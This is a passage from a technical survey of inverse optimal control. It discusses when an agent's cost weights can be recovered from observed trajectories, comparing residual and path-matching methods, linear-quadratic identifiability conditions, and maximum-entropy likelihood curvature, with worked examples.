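To rule out such solutions, the observer can check the action Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total cost with respect to all the inputs. At a minimum, it has no direction of negative curvature. Islam, Herrmann and Carrasco (2024), in *Solvability of the Inverse Optimal Control problem based on the minimum principle*, use a weaker check that looks at one step at a time. It requires the Hamiltonian, which combines the current cost with the costate times the dynamics, to have positive curvature in the input. They describe this condition, together with the first-order equations, as necessary and sufficient for optimality, but in general it isn't sufficient. The run above passes the discrete-time version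 of the check with weights (−1, 1), since the curvature in the input is 2, but a nearby run has lower cost. Their analysis avoids this problem because it concentrates on linear dynamics with nonnegative weights on squared states and inputs. The cost is then convex, so any trajectory that satisfies the first-order equations is a global minimum.

Second-order conditions can exclude some candidates from a larger kernel. For the object that starts at position 1, the weights (1, 2c, c, 1) satisfy the equations for every c, but the run is a saddle point when c is below −1/3. If the observer also assumes that the cost on the state is never negative, c must lie between 0 and 1, which still leaves infinitely many possibilities.

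Curvature conditions typically don't single out the true weights. If the true weights give the cost positive curvature in every direction, slightly different weights do too, so any small step within the kernel gives another cost for which the run is a local minimum. Sign conditions can sometimes identify the weights. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 0) and the only other direction in the kernel is (0, 1, −1). Moving either way along it makes a weight negative, so requiring nonnegative weights leaves one answer. Sign conditions can do this only if at least two of the true weights are zero.

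Even a confirmed local minimum may not be a global one. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) objects to the first-order approach for this reason, since a controller designed for the recovered cost may then perform unpredictably. This matters more for building a controller than for explaining a movement, because people and robots may well settle on movements that are only locally optimal.

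### How the method developed

Solving optimality conditions for an unknown cost is older than its use on trajectories. In *Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (2011), Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd considered someone who makes many separate decisions under known circumstances, such as a shopper facing different prices. The unknown weights and multipliers enter the optimality conditions linearly. Real decisions rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, so they proposed minimising the residuals, the amounts by which the conditions fail. With a convex penalty on the residuals, this is a convex problem, which a computer can solve reliably. The method must again exclude the all-zero weights by assumption, because they make every residual vanish.

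Their experiments tested the accuracy of predictions more than the recovery of weights. In one, they simulated 200 purchasing decisions over five products and fitted a quadratic utility function, although the true one had a different form. The relative prediction error on new data was 6%. In another, they observed 100 steps of a sophisticated controller and fitted a simpler one. The simpler controller's average cost was 173.4, compared with 173.0 for the original.

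A year later, Puydupin-Jamin, Johnson and Bretl (2012) applied the idea to trajectories in *A Convex Approach to Inverse Optimal Control*, treating the entire trajectory as one decision and the dynamics as its constraints. The forward problem also no longer had to be convex, because the fit is a linear least-squares problem either way.

The test system was a unicycle, a simple model of something that moves forward and turns. Its cost was the squared turning rate plus c times the squared forward speed, where c was the only unknown weight and had a true value of 3.7. The researchers added noise at four levels and averaged 60 noisy measurements of the path at each level. The method recovered c at all four levels, but it needed more points along the path when there was more noise. Each fit took 0.032 seconds.

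They then fitted recordings of people walking across a gymnasium to a porch whose position and orientation varied. The predicted paths resembled the real ones but did not match them perfectly, and they attributed the differences to the simple unicycle model. Predictions improved when they estimated c from 15 walks instead of one. Their equations left out the requirement that the path end at the porch, so they had to adjust the initial multipliers afterwards to make each predicted path end there.

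In *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013) moved the method to continuous time, where the costate is a curve rather than a list of T vectors. They choose the weights and the costate curve to minimise the integral of the squared residuals over the run. For given weights and initial costate, this has the form of a linear-quadratic control problem whose input is the costate's rate of change. The observer therefore solves one Riccati equation along the recorded path, then a small least-squares problem for the weights and initial costate.

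The paper also compared this method with three earlier ones, all of which solve the forward problem repeatedly. The first searches for weights whose predicted path is closest to the observed path. The second is the feature-matching method of Abbeel and Ng. The third, maximum-margin planning, searches for weights that give the observed path a lower cost than the alternatives, by a margin that grows with their distance from it.

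Johnson and colleagues used three systems: a random linear system with quadratic costs, the unicycle, and a thin elastic rod held at both ends. The rod fits the same mathematics because its resting shape locally minimises its elastic energy, with position along the rod playing the part of time and the stiffnesses playing the part of weights. For each system they ran 50 trials with random boundary conditions, and gave every method one perfect observation and the correct list of features. The averages were:

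| System and measure | Path matching | Feature matching | Maximum margin | Residual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: seconds | 280 | 68 | 117 | 4 |
| Linear: forward problems solved | 129 | 28 | 48 | 0 |
| Linear: error in weights | 0.070 | 0.171 | 0.699 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Unicycle: seconds | 448 | 63 | 280 | 2 |
| Unicycle: forward problems solved | 133 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Unicycle: error in weights | 0.033 | 0.512 | 0.523 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
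| Rod: seconds | 95 | 9 | 15 | 1 |
| Rod: forward problems solved | 71 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Rod: error in weights | 0.034 | 0.892 | 0.971 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The residual method was at least nine times as fast as any rival and far more accurate. However, the tests used perfect data from an exactly optimal agent, which suit it ideally. Feature matching had large errors in the weights, as expected, because it aims only to match the features. The path-matching method used a general-purpose search routine from MATLAB, and a better routine might have narrowed the gap in speed. The most informative result may be that path matching reproduced the linear system's trajectories with a squared error of about 0.00001 while its weights were still off by 0.07, which shows that a close match between paths is weaker evidence about the weights than it appears.

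In a second experiment, the true cost included terms missing from the list of features. When these terms were large, the four methods performed about equally well. As the terms shrank, the residual method kept improving on the linear system and the unicycle, while the others levelled off.

Neither paper established when the recovered weights are unique. Puydupin-Jamin and colleagues listed this as an open question, and Johnson and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear which observations would make their method fail. In *Finite-horizon inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear systems*, Molloy, Ford and Perez (2018) gave a sufficient condition for uniqueness in discrete time with complete trajectories. The condition is on the rank of a matrix computed from the recorded trajectory, so the observer can check it without knowing the true weights.

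One such test fixes the first weight at some positive number a and moves the first column of S, multiplied by a, to the other side of the equations. The remaining weights then have a unique least-squares solution if the remaining columns of S are linearly independent. For an optimal agent, this condition is equivalent to S having a one-dimensional kernel spanned by a vector whose first entry isn't zero. If the first feature is irrelevant, the observer has to put another one first, which may take some trial and error.

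A unique answer can still be wrong, and Molloy and colleagues prove uniqueness and correctness separately in their 2020 paper. If the rank condition holds, the method returns exactly one set of weights, even for an agent that was not optimal. These are the true weights, up to scale, only if the agent was optimal. The size of the residual helps to tell the cases apart, since it is zero when the trajectory satisfies the optimality equations.

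The 2018 method needs the complete trajectory and its horizon, and its computing time can grow with the cube of the trajectory's length. On the example with weights 1 and 5, it took 3.4 milliseconds to process the whole trajectory, while the 2020 method took 1.2 milliseconds and used only the first two steps.

These methods also differ in how they treat the costate equations when the data are imperfect. Islam and colleagues distinguish a soft-constrained version, which Johnson and colleagues use, from a hard-constrained one. The soft version allows errors in both the state and the input equations and leaves the final costate free. The hard version enforces the state equations exactly and sets the final costate to zero, as the elimination above does, so errors can appear only in the input equations. The hard version has fewer unknowns, but its final condition is wrong if the agent continued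 after the record ended. Islam and colleagues found cases where the soft version recovers the weights and the hard version doesn't.

### Residuals or repeated forward solutions

In the main alternative, path matching, one guesses the weights, solves the forward problem, compares the predicted path with the observed one, adjusts the weights and repeats. Solving the forward problem repeatedly takes a lot of computing time. Some researchers have avoided this for systems with a special structure, such as polynomial dynamics, but their methods don't help with nonlinear systems in general. Path matching can also fail when the forward problem has several local minima, because the solver may find a different minimum from the agent's and predict the wrong path even if the weights are right. The residual method avoids this problem because it evaluates the equations only on the path the agent took.

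Path matching has the advantage of measuring error in units that people care about, such as centimetres between two paths. A residual is a rate of change of cost, and a small one doesn't guarantee that the recovered weights predict a path close to the observed one. Its size also depends on the scale of the weights, so with imperfect data, different conventions for setting that scale, such as fixing the first weight or fixing the sum of the weights, can give different answers.

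The residual method also needs every state and input, and it treats the measured values as exact, so noise can bias the recovered weights. Bayen and Thai (2018) criticise earlier residual methods for both limitations in *Imputing a variational inequality function or a convex objective function*. Path matching can instead compare just the quantities that the observer measured.

For a complete and nearly noiseless record, it is better to start with the residual method. It took seconds at most in the published tests, and solving the forward problem once with the recovered weights shows whether they reproduce the path. That check would expose the saddle point described earlier, but it cannot show whether other weights reproduce the path equally well. For the object that starts at position 1 with velocity 0, a path-matching search would stop at the first c ≥ 0 it reached, with zero error and no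 sign that other values also fit. The rank of S shows that the run cannot determine c.

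## Which trajectories carry enough information

The rank of S depends on how the system moved. A longer record adds rows to the matrix, but a new row raises the rank only if it isn't a linear combination of the existing rows. The variety of motion in a trajectory, which engineers call excitation, determines how many independent equations the trajectory yields. An agent that does its job well may produce little excitation. For example, a good regulator soon brings the system to rest, and after that the observer learns almost nothing new.

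### Runs that leave weights undetermined

If the agent in the running example starts at x = 0, the best inputs are all zero for any positive weights. The gradients of x² and u² are then zero at every step, so S contains only zeros and every pair of weights satisfies the equations, however long the observer watches.

Resting somewhere else is a little more informative. Let x be the temperature of a room in degrees above the temperature outside. At each step the room loses half of this warmth and a heater adds u degrees, so x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + u(k+1). The features are discomfort, (x − 20)², and effort, u², with weights q and r. Holding the room at x takes an input of 0.5x, so the cost per step is q(x − 20)² + r(0.5x)². If the agent holds the room at 16 degrees, the derivative there, −8q + 8r, must be zero, so q = r. Every further step at 16 degrees repeats this equation, so if there were a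 third feature, the weights would stay ambiguous however long the observer watched.

A coordinate that never moves causes a similar problem. Suppose x1 and x2 each follow the rule of the running example, with separate inputs u1 and u2, and the features are x1², x2² and the total effort u1² + u2². If x2 starts at zero, the agent leaves it there, so the column of S for x2² is zero and the observer learns nothing about that weight. If both coordinates start away from zero, the observer can find all three weights up to scale by comparing each coordinate with effort, because the two coordinates share an effort term. If u1² and u2² were separate features, the cost would split into two unrelated problems, and the observer could not learn from any run how the agent weighs x1² against x2².

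Features can also be impossible to separate on a path where every coordinate changes. An example is the same two coordinates with the features x1² + x2², (x1 + x2)² and u1² + u2². If the coordinates start equal, they stay equal by symmetry. When both have the value s, the gradient of x1² + x2² is (2s, 2s) and the gradient of (x1 + x2)² is (4s, 4s). One column of S is therefore twice another, and the observer can find only a combination of the two weights. Starting at x1 = 3 and x2 = 1 instead separates the two features.

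### Counting equations by modes

For linear dynamics, quadratic features and a very long horizon, there is a simple limit on how much a path can reveal. The optimal gain K is then constant, so u(k+1) = −K·x(k) and the state follows x(k+1) = (A − BK)·x(k). Suppose that A − BK has n distinct real eigenvalues μ₁, …, μₙ, none of them zero, with eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ. A state that starts along one eigenvector stays on that line and is multiplied by the same μ at every step. This motion is called a mode, and every path is a sum of modes:

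x(k) = c₁μ₁ᵏv₁ + … + cₙμₙᵏvₙ

The path excites a mode if the mode's coefficient c isn't zero.

Take a path that follows a single mode, with c = 1. The gradients of quadratic features are linear in the state and the input, so they too are multiplied by μ at each step. In a very long run, so is the costate, which means that λ(k) = μᵏℓ for some fixed vector ℓ. Let Q be the matrix of the state cost, whose entries are linear in the weights. The state equation becomes

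ℓ = 2Qv + μAᵀℓ

If I − μAᵀ is invertible, this gives ℓ as a linear function of the weights. The input equation at step k is then μᵏ times a fixed set of m equations, where m is the number of inputs. Later steps repeat these equations with smaller coefficients. A path that follows one mode therefore gives at most m independent equations for the weights.

If the path excites every mode, the input equation at step k is a sum:

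μ₁ᵏe₁(w) + … + μₙᵏeₙ(w) = 0

Here eᵢ(w) denotes the m expressions for mode i. Because the μ's differ, n consecutive steps force each eᵢ(w) to be zero separately. (The powers of the μ's form a Vandermonde matrix, which is invertible when the μ's are distinct and nonzero.) The path then gives at most nm independent equations. Counting the entries of K gives the same limit, because K is an m × n matrix and an observer who already knows the dynamics can learn at most the entries of K from an endless, exactly optimal run.

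Finding the weights up to scale requires one fewer equation than there are features. Complex eigenvalues don't change the count, because they come in pairs, each pair counts as two modes, and a real-valued trajectory excites both or neither.

The limit depends on the features being quadratic. Suppose the observer in the running example adds x⁴ to the list, although the agent doesn't care about it. The observer can conclude that the weight of x⁴ is zero, even though the limit would allow only one equation for the three weights, since the system has one mode and one input. The gradient of x⁴ shrinks by a factor of μ³ per step, rather than μ as for the quadratic features, so its part of the equations has to vanish separately.

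### One mode or two

The object on a line has two states and one input, so a path along one mode gives at most one equation and a path with both modes gives at most two. Let the features be x1², x2² and u², with weights q₁, q₂ and r. For this system, each excited mode gives the equation

q₁ − q₂·s + r·s² = 0, where s = (1 − μ)²/μ

Suppose the agent's true weights are (4, 11, 6). The equation then has roots s = 1/2 and s = 4/3, which correspond to the modes μ = 1/2 and μ = 1/3. The table shows the start of two runs by this agent.

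| Step k | One mode: position | One mode: velocity | One mode: input | Both modes: position | Both modes: velocity | Both modes: input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | −8 | – | 36 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 8 | −4 | 4 | 36 | −12 | −12 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 24 | −10 | 2 |

In the run from position 16, every quantity halves at each step, so the run gives only the equation for s = 1/2, which is 4q₁ − 2q₂ + r = 0. The true weights satisfy it, but so do the weights (1, 3, 2). An agent with those weights has the modes 0.5 and 0.382 and would follow the same path forever from this start.

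The run from position 36 adds the equation for s = 4/3, which is 9q₁ − 12q₂ + 16r = 0. Only multiples of (4, 11, 6) satisfy both equations. An agent with weights (1, 3, 2) would have differed at the first step of this run, with an input of about −11.1 instead of −12. The starting state therefore matters more here than the length of the record.

Now add x1·x2 to the list, with weight q₁₂. The equation for each mode becomes

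q₁ − (q₂ − q₁₂/2)·s + r·s² = 0

Identifying four weights up to scale requires three independent equations. A trajectory of this system gives at most two, however long it is, so it cannot determine the weights. Adding 2c to q₁₂ and c to q₂ leaves every equation unchanged, which is the position-velocity ambiguity found earlier through potential shaping.

### From the gain to the cost

On an infinite horizon, the observer can first find K from the trajectory and then find the cost from K. One trajectory can be enough to find K because K is constant, so the observer can combine the equations u = −Kx from different times, and n linearly independent states determine K. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence* uses this approach with a single trajectory and assumes persistent excitation, meaning that the state moves in enough directions for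 least squares to find K. The paper defends this assumption on the grounds that disturbances in real systems keep the state moving.

The second part is often impossible. Zhang and Ringh, whose 2023 paper on average costs supplied the earlier condition for ambiguity, show that for a fixed input cost, K never determines a positive definite state cost Q (one that penalizes every nonzero state) when there are fewer inputs than states. K always determines Q if there are as many independent inputs as states.

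The proof of the negative result uses a direction v in which no input can push the state immediately, so Bᵀv = 0. The potential (vᵀx)² then gives a change in Q that leaves K the same. If Q is positive definite, it stays so under any sufficiently small change of this kind. If Q is only positive semidefinite, some changes may be inadmissible, but the ambiguity can remain, as it does for the object on a line when the cost includes only squared position and effort.

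This theorem also shows that the number of independent equations can be lower than its upper limit, nm. With three states and two inputs, Q has six separate entries and the limit is six equations, yet Q is ambiguous whenever it is positive definite. The undetectable changes to Q correspond to symmetric matrices ΔP with BᵀΔP = 0, which form a space of dimension (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2. Subtracting this dimension from the number of entries in Q leaves nm − m(m − 1)/2 independent equations, which is five in this case.

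Zhang and Ringh estimate the agent's gain instead of the weights. Their estimator uses many noisy trials, with starting states that vary in every direction, and converges to the true gain as the number of trials grows. The gain is enough to predict the agent's behavior. Recovering the weights requires shortening the list of features until it can't express the undetectable changes. The list x1², x2² and u² met this condition for the object on a line.

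### Why a finite horizon can help

With a finite horizon, the gain changes as the end approaches. In the three-step run that started at 13, the agent's input was -8/13 times the state, then -3/5 and then -1/2. The agent corrects a smaller fraction of the state near the end because a correction has fewer steps left in which to reduce the cost. All these gains depend on the same weights, so each new gain can add equations for them.

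For the object on a line, this can resolve the ambiguity that defeats an endless record. Suppose that the true weights on x1², x1·x2, x2² and u² are (1, 0, 1, 1) and that the run lasts three steps from rest at position 35. The best inputs are −14, 4 and 5. The gains on position and velocity are (0.4, 1.2) at the first step, (0.286, 1) at the second and (0, 0.5) at the third. The matrix S is:

| Input | x1² | x1·x2 | x2² | u² |
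|---|---|---|---|---|
| u(1) | 86 | 47 | −58 | −28 |
| u(2) | 22 | 27 | −30 | 8 |
| u(3) | 0 | 11 | −10 | 10 |

The system of equations has rank three, so only multiples of (1, 0, 1, 1) satisfy all of them. Three steps therefore determine the four weights up to a common factor, provided the observer knows that the run ended after the third step and that the final state carried no extra cost.

The advantage shrinks quickly as the horizon grows. The difference between the competing costs depends only on the position the object would reach if it continued at its last velocity for one more step. After 20 steps, this agent would have brought that position to less than a millionth of the starting distance. Perfect data would still identify the weights, but a small measurement error would hide the difference.

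*Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations* (Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar benefit in a harder problem, where the dynamics are also unknown and the observer sees the state with noise. On an infinite horizon, the parameters were not identifiable from measurements of the controlled system alone. A finite horizon and partial measurements of the inputs each improved parameter recovery.

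All of this requires the agent to get closer to the end of its planning horizon. Many controllers instead plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out only the first input, and then plan again over the same number of steps. The end therefore stays the same number of steps away, and the gain stays constant. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) studies such agents, including the case where unknown terms linear in the state and the input are added to a known quadratic cost. These terms shift every input by the same amount, whatever the state, so observations after the first don't narrow the set of possible linear terms. The shift has m entries, while the linear terms have n + m coefficients, so at least n degrees of freedom remain undetermined.

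### How many runs a finite horizon takes

The earlier theorem of Zhang and colleagues starts from the gains at every step, which someone observing only trajectories doesn't have. Their 2018 paper also shows that, under that theorem's assumptions, Q is unique if the data include n runs whose second-to-last states are linearly independent.

Potential shaping explains why the states near the end matter. Let ΔP again be a symmetric matrix with BᵀΔP = 0. Changing Q by the corresponding amount adds a boundary term that depends on the final state, and the change cannot be detected from a run if ΔP times that run's final state is zero. In this problem the last input is always zero, because it could only affect a state that has no cost. The final state is therefore A times the second-last state. If n of the runs have linearly independent second-last states, their final states are also linearly independent,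 and any nonzero ΔP can be detected.

By the same argument, a change goes undetected in a single run if ΔP vanishes on the m columns of B and on the final state, which leaves at least n − m − 1 directions free. The table gives the minimum number of independent undetectable changes in a full matrix Q when the final states are independent of each other and of the columns of B.

| States n | Inputs m | Entries in Q | Endless horizon | One finite run | Two finite runs |
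|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A zero means only that this argument reveals no ambiguity, since a poorly excited run can always leave more ambiguity than the argument reveals. The last row applies to a linear model of an arm with two joints and two motors, where one run can't determine the whole state cost, however long it lasts.

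An example in the 2018 paper, with three states, one input and a single run of 15 time points, agrees with the table. The run supplies 13 equations for the six entries of Q, but Zhang and colleagues found that one direction in Q remained undetermined. They still recovered the true matrix because it was only semidefinite, and any move along that direction would have made the cost negative for some states. They also prove that when the true Q is positive definite, the requirement that the cost not be negative can't resolve an undetermined direction, so the equations alone must determine Q. One run is therefore never enough for a positive definite Q when n is greater than m + 1. At least n − m runs are necessary, and n suitable runs are sufficient.

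Zhang and colleagues provide a rank test for any set of runs, using a matrix built from the recorded states. An observer with fewer than n runs can use it to check whether the data are enough.

Zhang and Ringh (2022), in *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems*, extend the theory to more realistic recordings, in which random disturbances affect the motion, measurements contain noise and trials differ in length. They also allow the cost to be negative in some directions and to include a term linear in the state. They again assume that the input cost is fixed, A is invertible and the dynamics are controllable. They also assume that the observer knows the longest horizon, which is at least n + 1 and occurs with positive probability. Under these assumptions, the behaviour of the controlled system at all times determines both the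 quadratic and linear parts of the state cost.

Their data are many independent trials, and their excitation condition is that starting states can lie in any direction from the origin for every trial length that occurs. They align the trials at the end instead of the beginning. This suits the problem because the gain depends on how many steps remain. Their estimator converges to the true cost as the number of trials grows, so the result does not apply to a single run. Allowing negative costs also removes the constraint that the 15-point example relied on.

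*System identification approach for inverse optimal control of finite-horizon linear quadratic regulators* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2021) places its conditions on the model, not on the exact recorded states or inputs. The observer has noisy measurements of only part of the state. The method treats the optimality equations as one system, with states running forwards in time and costates running backwards, driven by the boundary conditions at the two ends. It recovers the parameters up to a common scale when there is no noise, and its estimates are consistent when the noise is white.

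A condition on the model can't guarantee that every run is sufficient by itself. A run that starts at zero stays there whatever the model is, so the starting states still have to supply the excitation. The argument from final states also applies here, so if the terminal cost is known and a positive definite Q is completely unknown, one run is too few when n is greater than m + 1. Measuring only part of the state can't make one run enough.

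*Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* (2024) considers an agent tracking a target that the observer doesn't know. It assumes a known horizon of at least 2n steps and states that identifying the cost requires multiple trajectories. *Data-driven inverse optimal control for linear quadratic tracking with unknown target states* (Cheng, Yu and Li, 2026) extends the tracking problem to unknown dynamics and also uses a set of optimal trajectories, with or without measurement noise.

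Even data on a whole population may not remove the need for a second trajectory from a different starting point. *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs* (2026) considers mean-field games, in which each member of a very large population responds to the population's overall distribution. A trajectory in this setting is the path of the population's mean and covariance. With n state variables, the covariance at each time gives n(n + 1)/2 independent equations for the n² entries of an unknown matrix that governs how members respond to their own state. When n is 2, there are three equations for four unknowns. The paper concludes that one such trajectory is insufficient whenever n is greater than 1.

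Continuous-time results often assume that the observer already knows the gain matrix K(t) over the whole horizon, which takes at least n runs to recover. Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that n independent starting states are enough for the entire horizon, because the states remain independent under the controlled motion.

*Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines which of the three cost matrices such an observer can recover: Q for the state, R for the input and F for the final state. If Q and F are known, R is unique exactly when the rows of K(t) are linearly independent over the horizon, meaning that the agent's control law uses every fixed combination of inputs at some point. It is sufficient for K(t) to have full rank at a single moment. If R is known and the system is controllable, Q and F each determine the other.

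Knowing F alone can also be enough to identify Q and R. If F is positive definite and the columns of B are linearly independent, the gain at the final time determines R. If the system is also controllable, R and F then determine Q.

Knowing R alone usually isn't enough to determine Q and F. Li, Yao and Hu (2018), in *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem*, showed that when R is known, each admissible Q has only one matching F, but many such pairs may produce the same gains. Cao and Li's paper gives a rank condition under which the pair is unique. This condition can't hold with fewer inputs than states, because changes in Q and F can cancel. If all three matrices are unknown, the usual scale ambiguity also remains.

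## Maximum-entropy behaviour and the curvature of the likelihood in the weights

An agent that follows the maximum-entropy model almost never takes exactly the best path, so usually no set of weights satisfies the optimality equations for a long trajectory. The observer instead computes the likelihood, the probability of the recorded trajectory under each candidate set of weights, and measures how sharply it peaks.

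### The gradient and the weight Hessian

Let F(τ) be the vector of total features of a trajectory τ, so that its cost is J(τ) = w·F(τ). With deterministic dynamics, the model is

p(τ | w) = exp(−w·F(τ)/β) / Z(w)

Here β is the temperature, a known number that sets how random the agent is. (The earlier examples had β = 1.) Maximising this probability is the same as minimising the loss

L(w) = −β·log p(τ | w) = w·F(τ) + β·log Z(w)

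Z is a sum of exponentials, and differentiating it with respect to wᵢ multiplies each term by −Fᵢ/β. Dividing by Z then turns the sum into an average over the model's trajectories. The derivative of β·log Z is therefore minus the expected total of feature i, and

gradient of L = F(τ) − E[F]

At the minimum, the observed features equal the expected ones, which is Abbeel and Ng's matching condition. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2024) shows that when rewards are linear in the features, maximising entropy under this condition is the dual of maximising likelihood.

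Differentiating again gives the weight Hessian:

H(w) = Cov(F)/β

The Hessian of the loss with respect to w is the covariance matrix of the total features under the model with weights w, divided by the temperature. The observed trajectory does not appear in it, because it enters the loss only through a term that is linear in w. The trajectory therefore affects where the minimum lies, but not the curvature at any given weights. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the loss is convex and every local minimum is a global one.

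As an example, suppose a driver chooses among four routes, and the features are miles and turns:

| Route | Miles | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 7 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

If both weights are zero, the routes are equally probable and the expected totals are 4 miles and 4 turns. If the driver takes B, the gradient at zero weights is (3 − 4, 3 − 4) = (−1, −1), so raising both weights lowers the loss. With β = 1, the weight Hessian there has diagonal entries of 3.5 and off-diagonal entries of −2.75. The Hessian would be the same if the driver had taken C.

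### Weight changes that no data can reveal

Let v be a change in the weights. The curvature of the loss along v is the variance of v·F divided by β, which is zero only if v·F is the same on every path the agent could take. Such a change adds the same amount to every path's cost, so it leaves the distribution over paths unchanged, whereas any other change alters it. The kernel of H is therefore exactly the set of weight changes that cannot be detected from any amount of data.

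If A and C were the only routes, for instance, miles plus turns would equal 9 on each route, so adding the same amount to both weights would not change the driver's choices.

This argument doesn't depend on w, because the model gives every path a nonzero probability for any weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the general result for finite horizons and bounded features, with very general state and input spaces and possibly random dynamics. The kernel of H is the same at every weight vector, so if H is positive definite at one, the weights are identifiable everywhere. With deterministic dynamics and bounded inputs, an observer can test this at w = 0, where the agent acts completely at random, by simulating that behaviour and computing the covariance of the features. This test doesn't require a recorded trajectory.

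The amount of curvature does vary with w. In the route example, the curvature in the direction (1, 1) is 1.5 when both weights are zero and about 0.012 when both are 3. A driver whose weights are both 3 takes route B on 99.7% of trips, so an observer would need a great many trips to distinguish weights of 3 from weights of 4.

### How fast the error falls with more trajectories

The main theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour concerns an observer who has n independent trajectories and estimates d weights by minimising the average loss. It assumes that the weights lie in a ball of known radius, that the feature totals are bounded and that H is positive definite. The theorem measures the error as (ŵ − w)ᵀH(ŵ − w), where ŵ is the estimate, so an error counts for more if it has more effect on behaviour. For deterministic dynamics and an agent that really follows the model, this squared error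 is at most of order

βd/n

with high probability, apart from a logarithmic factor and a remainder that shrinks as 1/n². If the agent doesn't follow the model, the estimate approaches the weights whose law is closest to the agent's.

In the proof, the average observed features differ from their expected values by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n. Near the true weights, the loss is approximately quadratic with curvature H, so the error in the weights is roughly this difference multiplied by the inverse of H. The squared error therefore shrinks as 1/n. To justify the quadratic approximation, the researchers show that a small change in the weights causes only a limited relative change in H.

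They also prove that no other method can achieve a better rate. For any small neighbourhood of any weight vector, once n is large enough, every estimator has a squared error of at least c·βd/n with probability at least one half for some true weights in that neighbourhood. The upper and lower bounds depend on n and d in the same way, up to logarithmic factors, but the constant c in the proof is only about 0.00014, so the bounds are far apart numerically.

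The upper bound applies only once the estimate is likely to land where the loss is nearly quadratic, which requires a minimum number of trajectories. Let B be a bound on the length of the feature vector F, λ the smallest eigenvalue of H at the true weights, and δ the probability of failure that the observer will accept. For deterministic dynamics and a correct model, the required number is of order

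B²·d·log(1/δ) / (βλ)

The explicit constants in the proof imply a large number of trajectories even in the best case. Because H is a covariance matrix divided by β, λ can't exceed B²/(βd). With the paper's bounds, n must therefore be at least about 80·d²·log(2/δ), which is nearly 1,200 trajectories for two features and 95% confidence. The constants are probably much larger than necessary, since the researchers did not try to optimise them.

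Longer trajectories don't remove this requirement. If the feature totals and the curvature both grow in proportion to the horizon T, the required number of trajectories increases with T, because B² grows faster than λ.

Another theorem sets no minimum number of trajectories and formally covers n = 1, but its bound is then useless. For deterministic dynamics and a correct model, the error bound is larger than the greatest error possible inside the assumed ball. A further result bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the true and estimated trajectory distributions, but the bound for one trajectory is above 4, and this distance can never exceed 2.

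The theorems establish that the full law identifies the weights and that the error shrinks at a known rate as the number of trajectories grows. They therefore don't guarantee a good estimate from a single long trajectory, though they don't rule one out.

### When chance affects the path

With random dynamics, total features vary with both the agent's choices and luck. A driver who meets a series of red lights has a long journey whatever their preferences. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour split the covariance of the features into a part from choices and a part from luck, and show that only the part from choices contributes to the weight Hessian. At each step, this part measures how much the chosen input changes the expected feature totals from then on, compared with the agent's average choice in the same state.

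Luck still affects the estimate if the observer matches total features. It adds noise to the observed totals without adding curvature, so the factor βd in the error rate increases. The general bounds also weaken, which can raise the minimum number of trajectories by a factor of T² or more.

The observer could avoid this noise by using only the probabilities of the agent's choices. Zeng and colleagues write the likelihood of an observed history this way, since the transition probabilities don't depend on the reward weights and so drop out of the maximisation. They also point out that economists derive the same choice probabilities by assuming that the agent optimises exactly. In the economists' model, each available action also has a small random reward that the agent sees and the observer doesn't, which makes the agent's choices look random to the observer.

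With random dynamics, the negative log-likelihood of the choices can be non-convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with a single recorded trajectory. An agent starts in state x, where action a leads to state y and action b leads to x or y with equal probability. The agent then chooses once more, and this time action a earns an unknown reward that depends on the state, while action b earns nothing. In the recorded run, the agent chooses b, lands in y and chooses a. The negative log-likelihood is 1.29 with rewards of 2 in x and 4 in y, and 1.48 with rewards of −4 and 2. Halfway between, at −1 and 3, it is 1.64, which is higher than at either end. Gradient descent is therefore not guaranteed to find the best fit. Feature matching keeps a convex loss but uses the data less efficiently. It is unknown whether any practical method avoids both problems, even when there are only a few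 states.

### One action, one draw

A single action is enough to show why one trajectory can fail even though its law identifies the weights. Let the agent choose a number u once, with features (u − 1)² and u² and weights w₁ and w₂. The first feature pulls u towards 1 and the second pulls it towards 0. With β = 1, completing the square in the exponent gives a Gaussian distribution with

mean = w₁/(w₁ + w₂) and variance = 1/(2(w₁ + w₂))

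The mean gives the ratio of the weights and the spread gives their scale. An observer who knows both can solve for w₁ and w₂, so the law identifies the weights completely. If the true weights are 3 and 1, the mean is 0.75 and the variance is 0.125. The weight Hessian is then

| | (u − 1)² | u² |
|---|---|---|
| (u − 1)² | 0.0625 | −0.0625 |
| u² | −0.0625 | 0.3125 |

Its determinant is positive, as it should be for identifiable weights. The 2026 theorems don't strictly apply because the action is unbounded here, but restricting u to a wide interval would make very little difference. For many draws, the inverse of this matrix gives the approximate errors. After 100 draws, the standard error is about 0.45 for w₁ and 0.2 for w₂.

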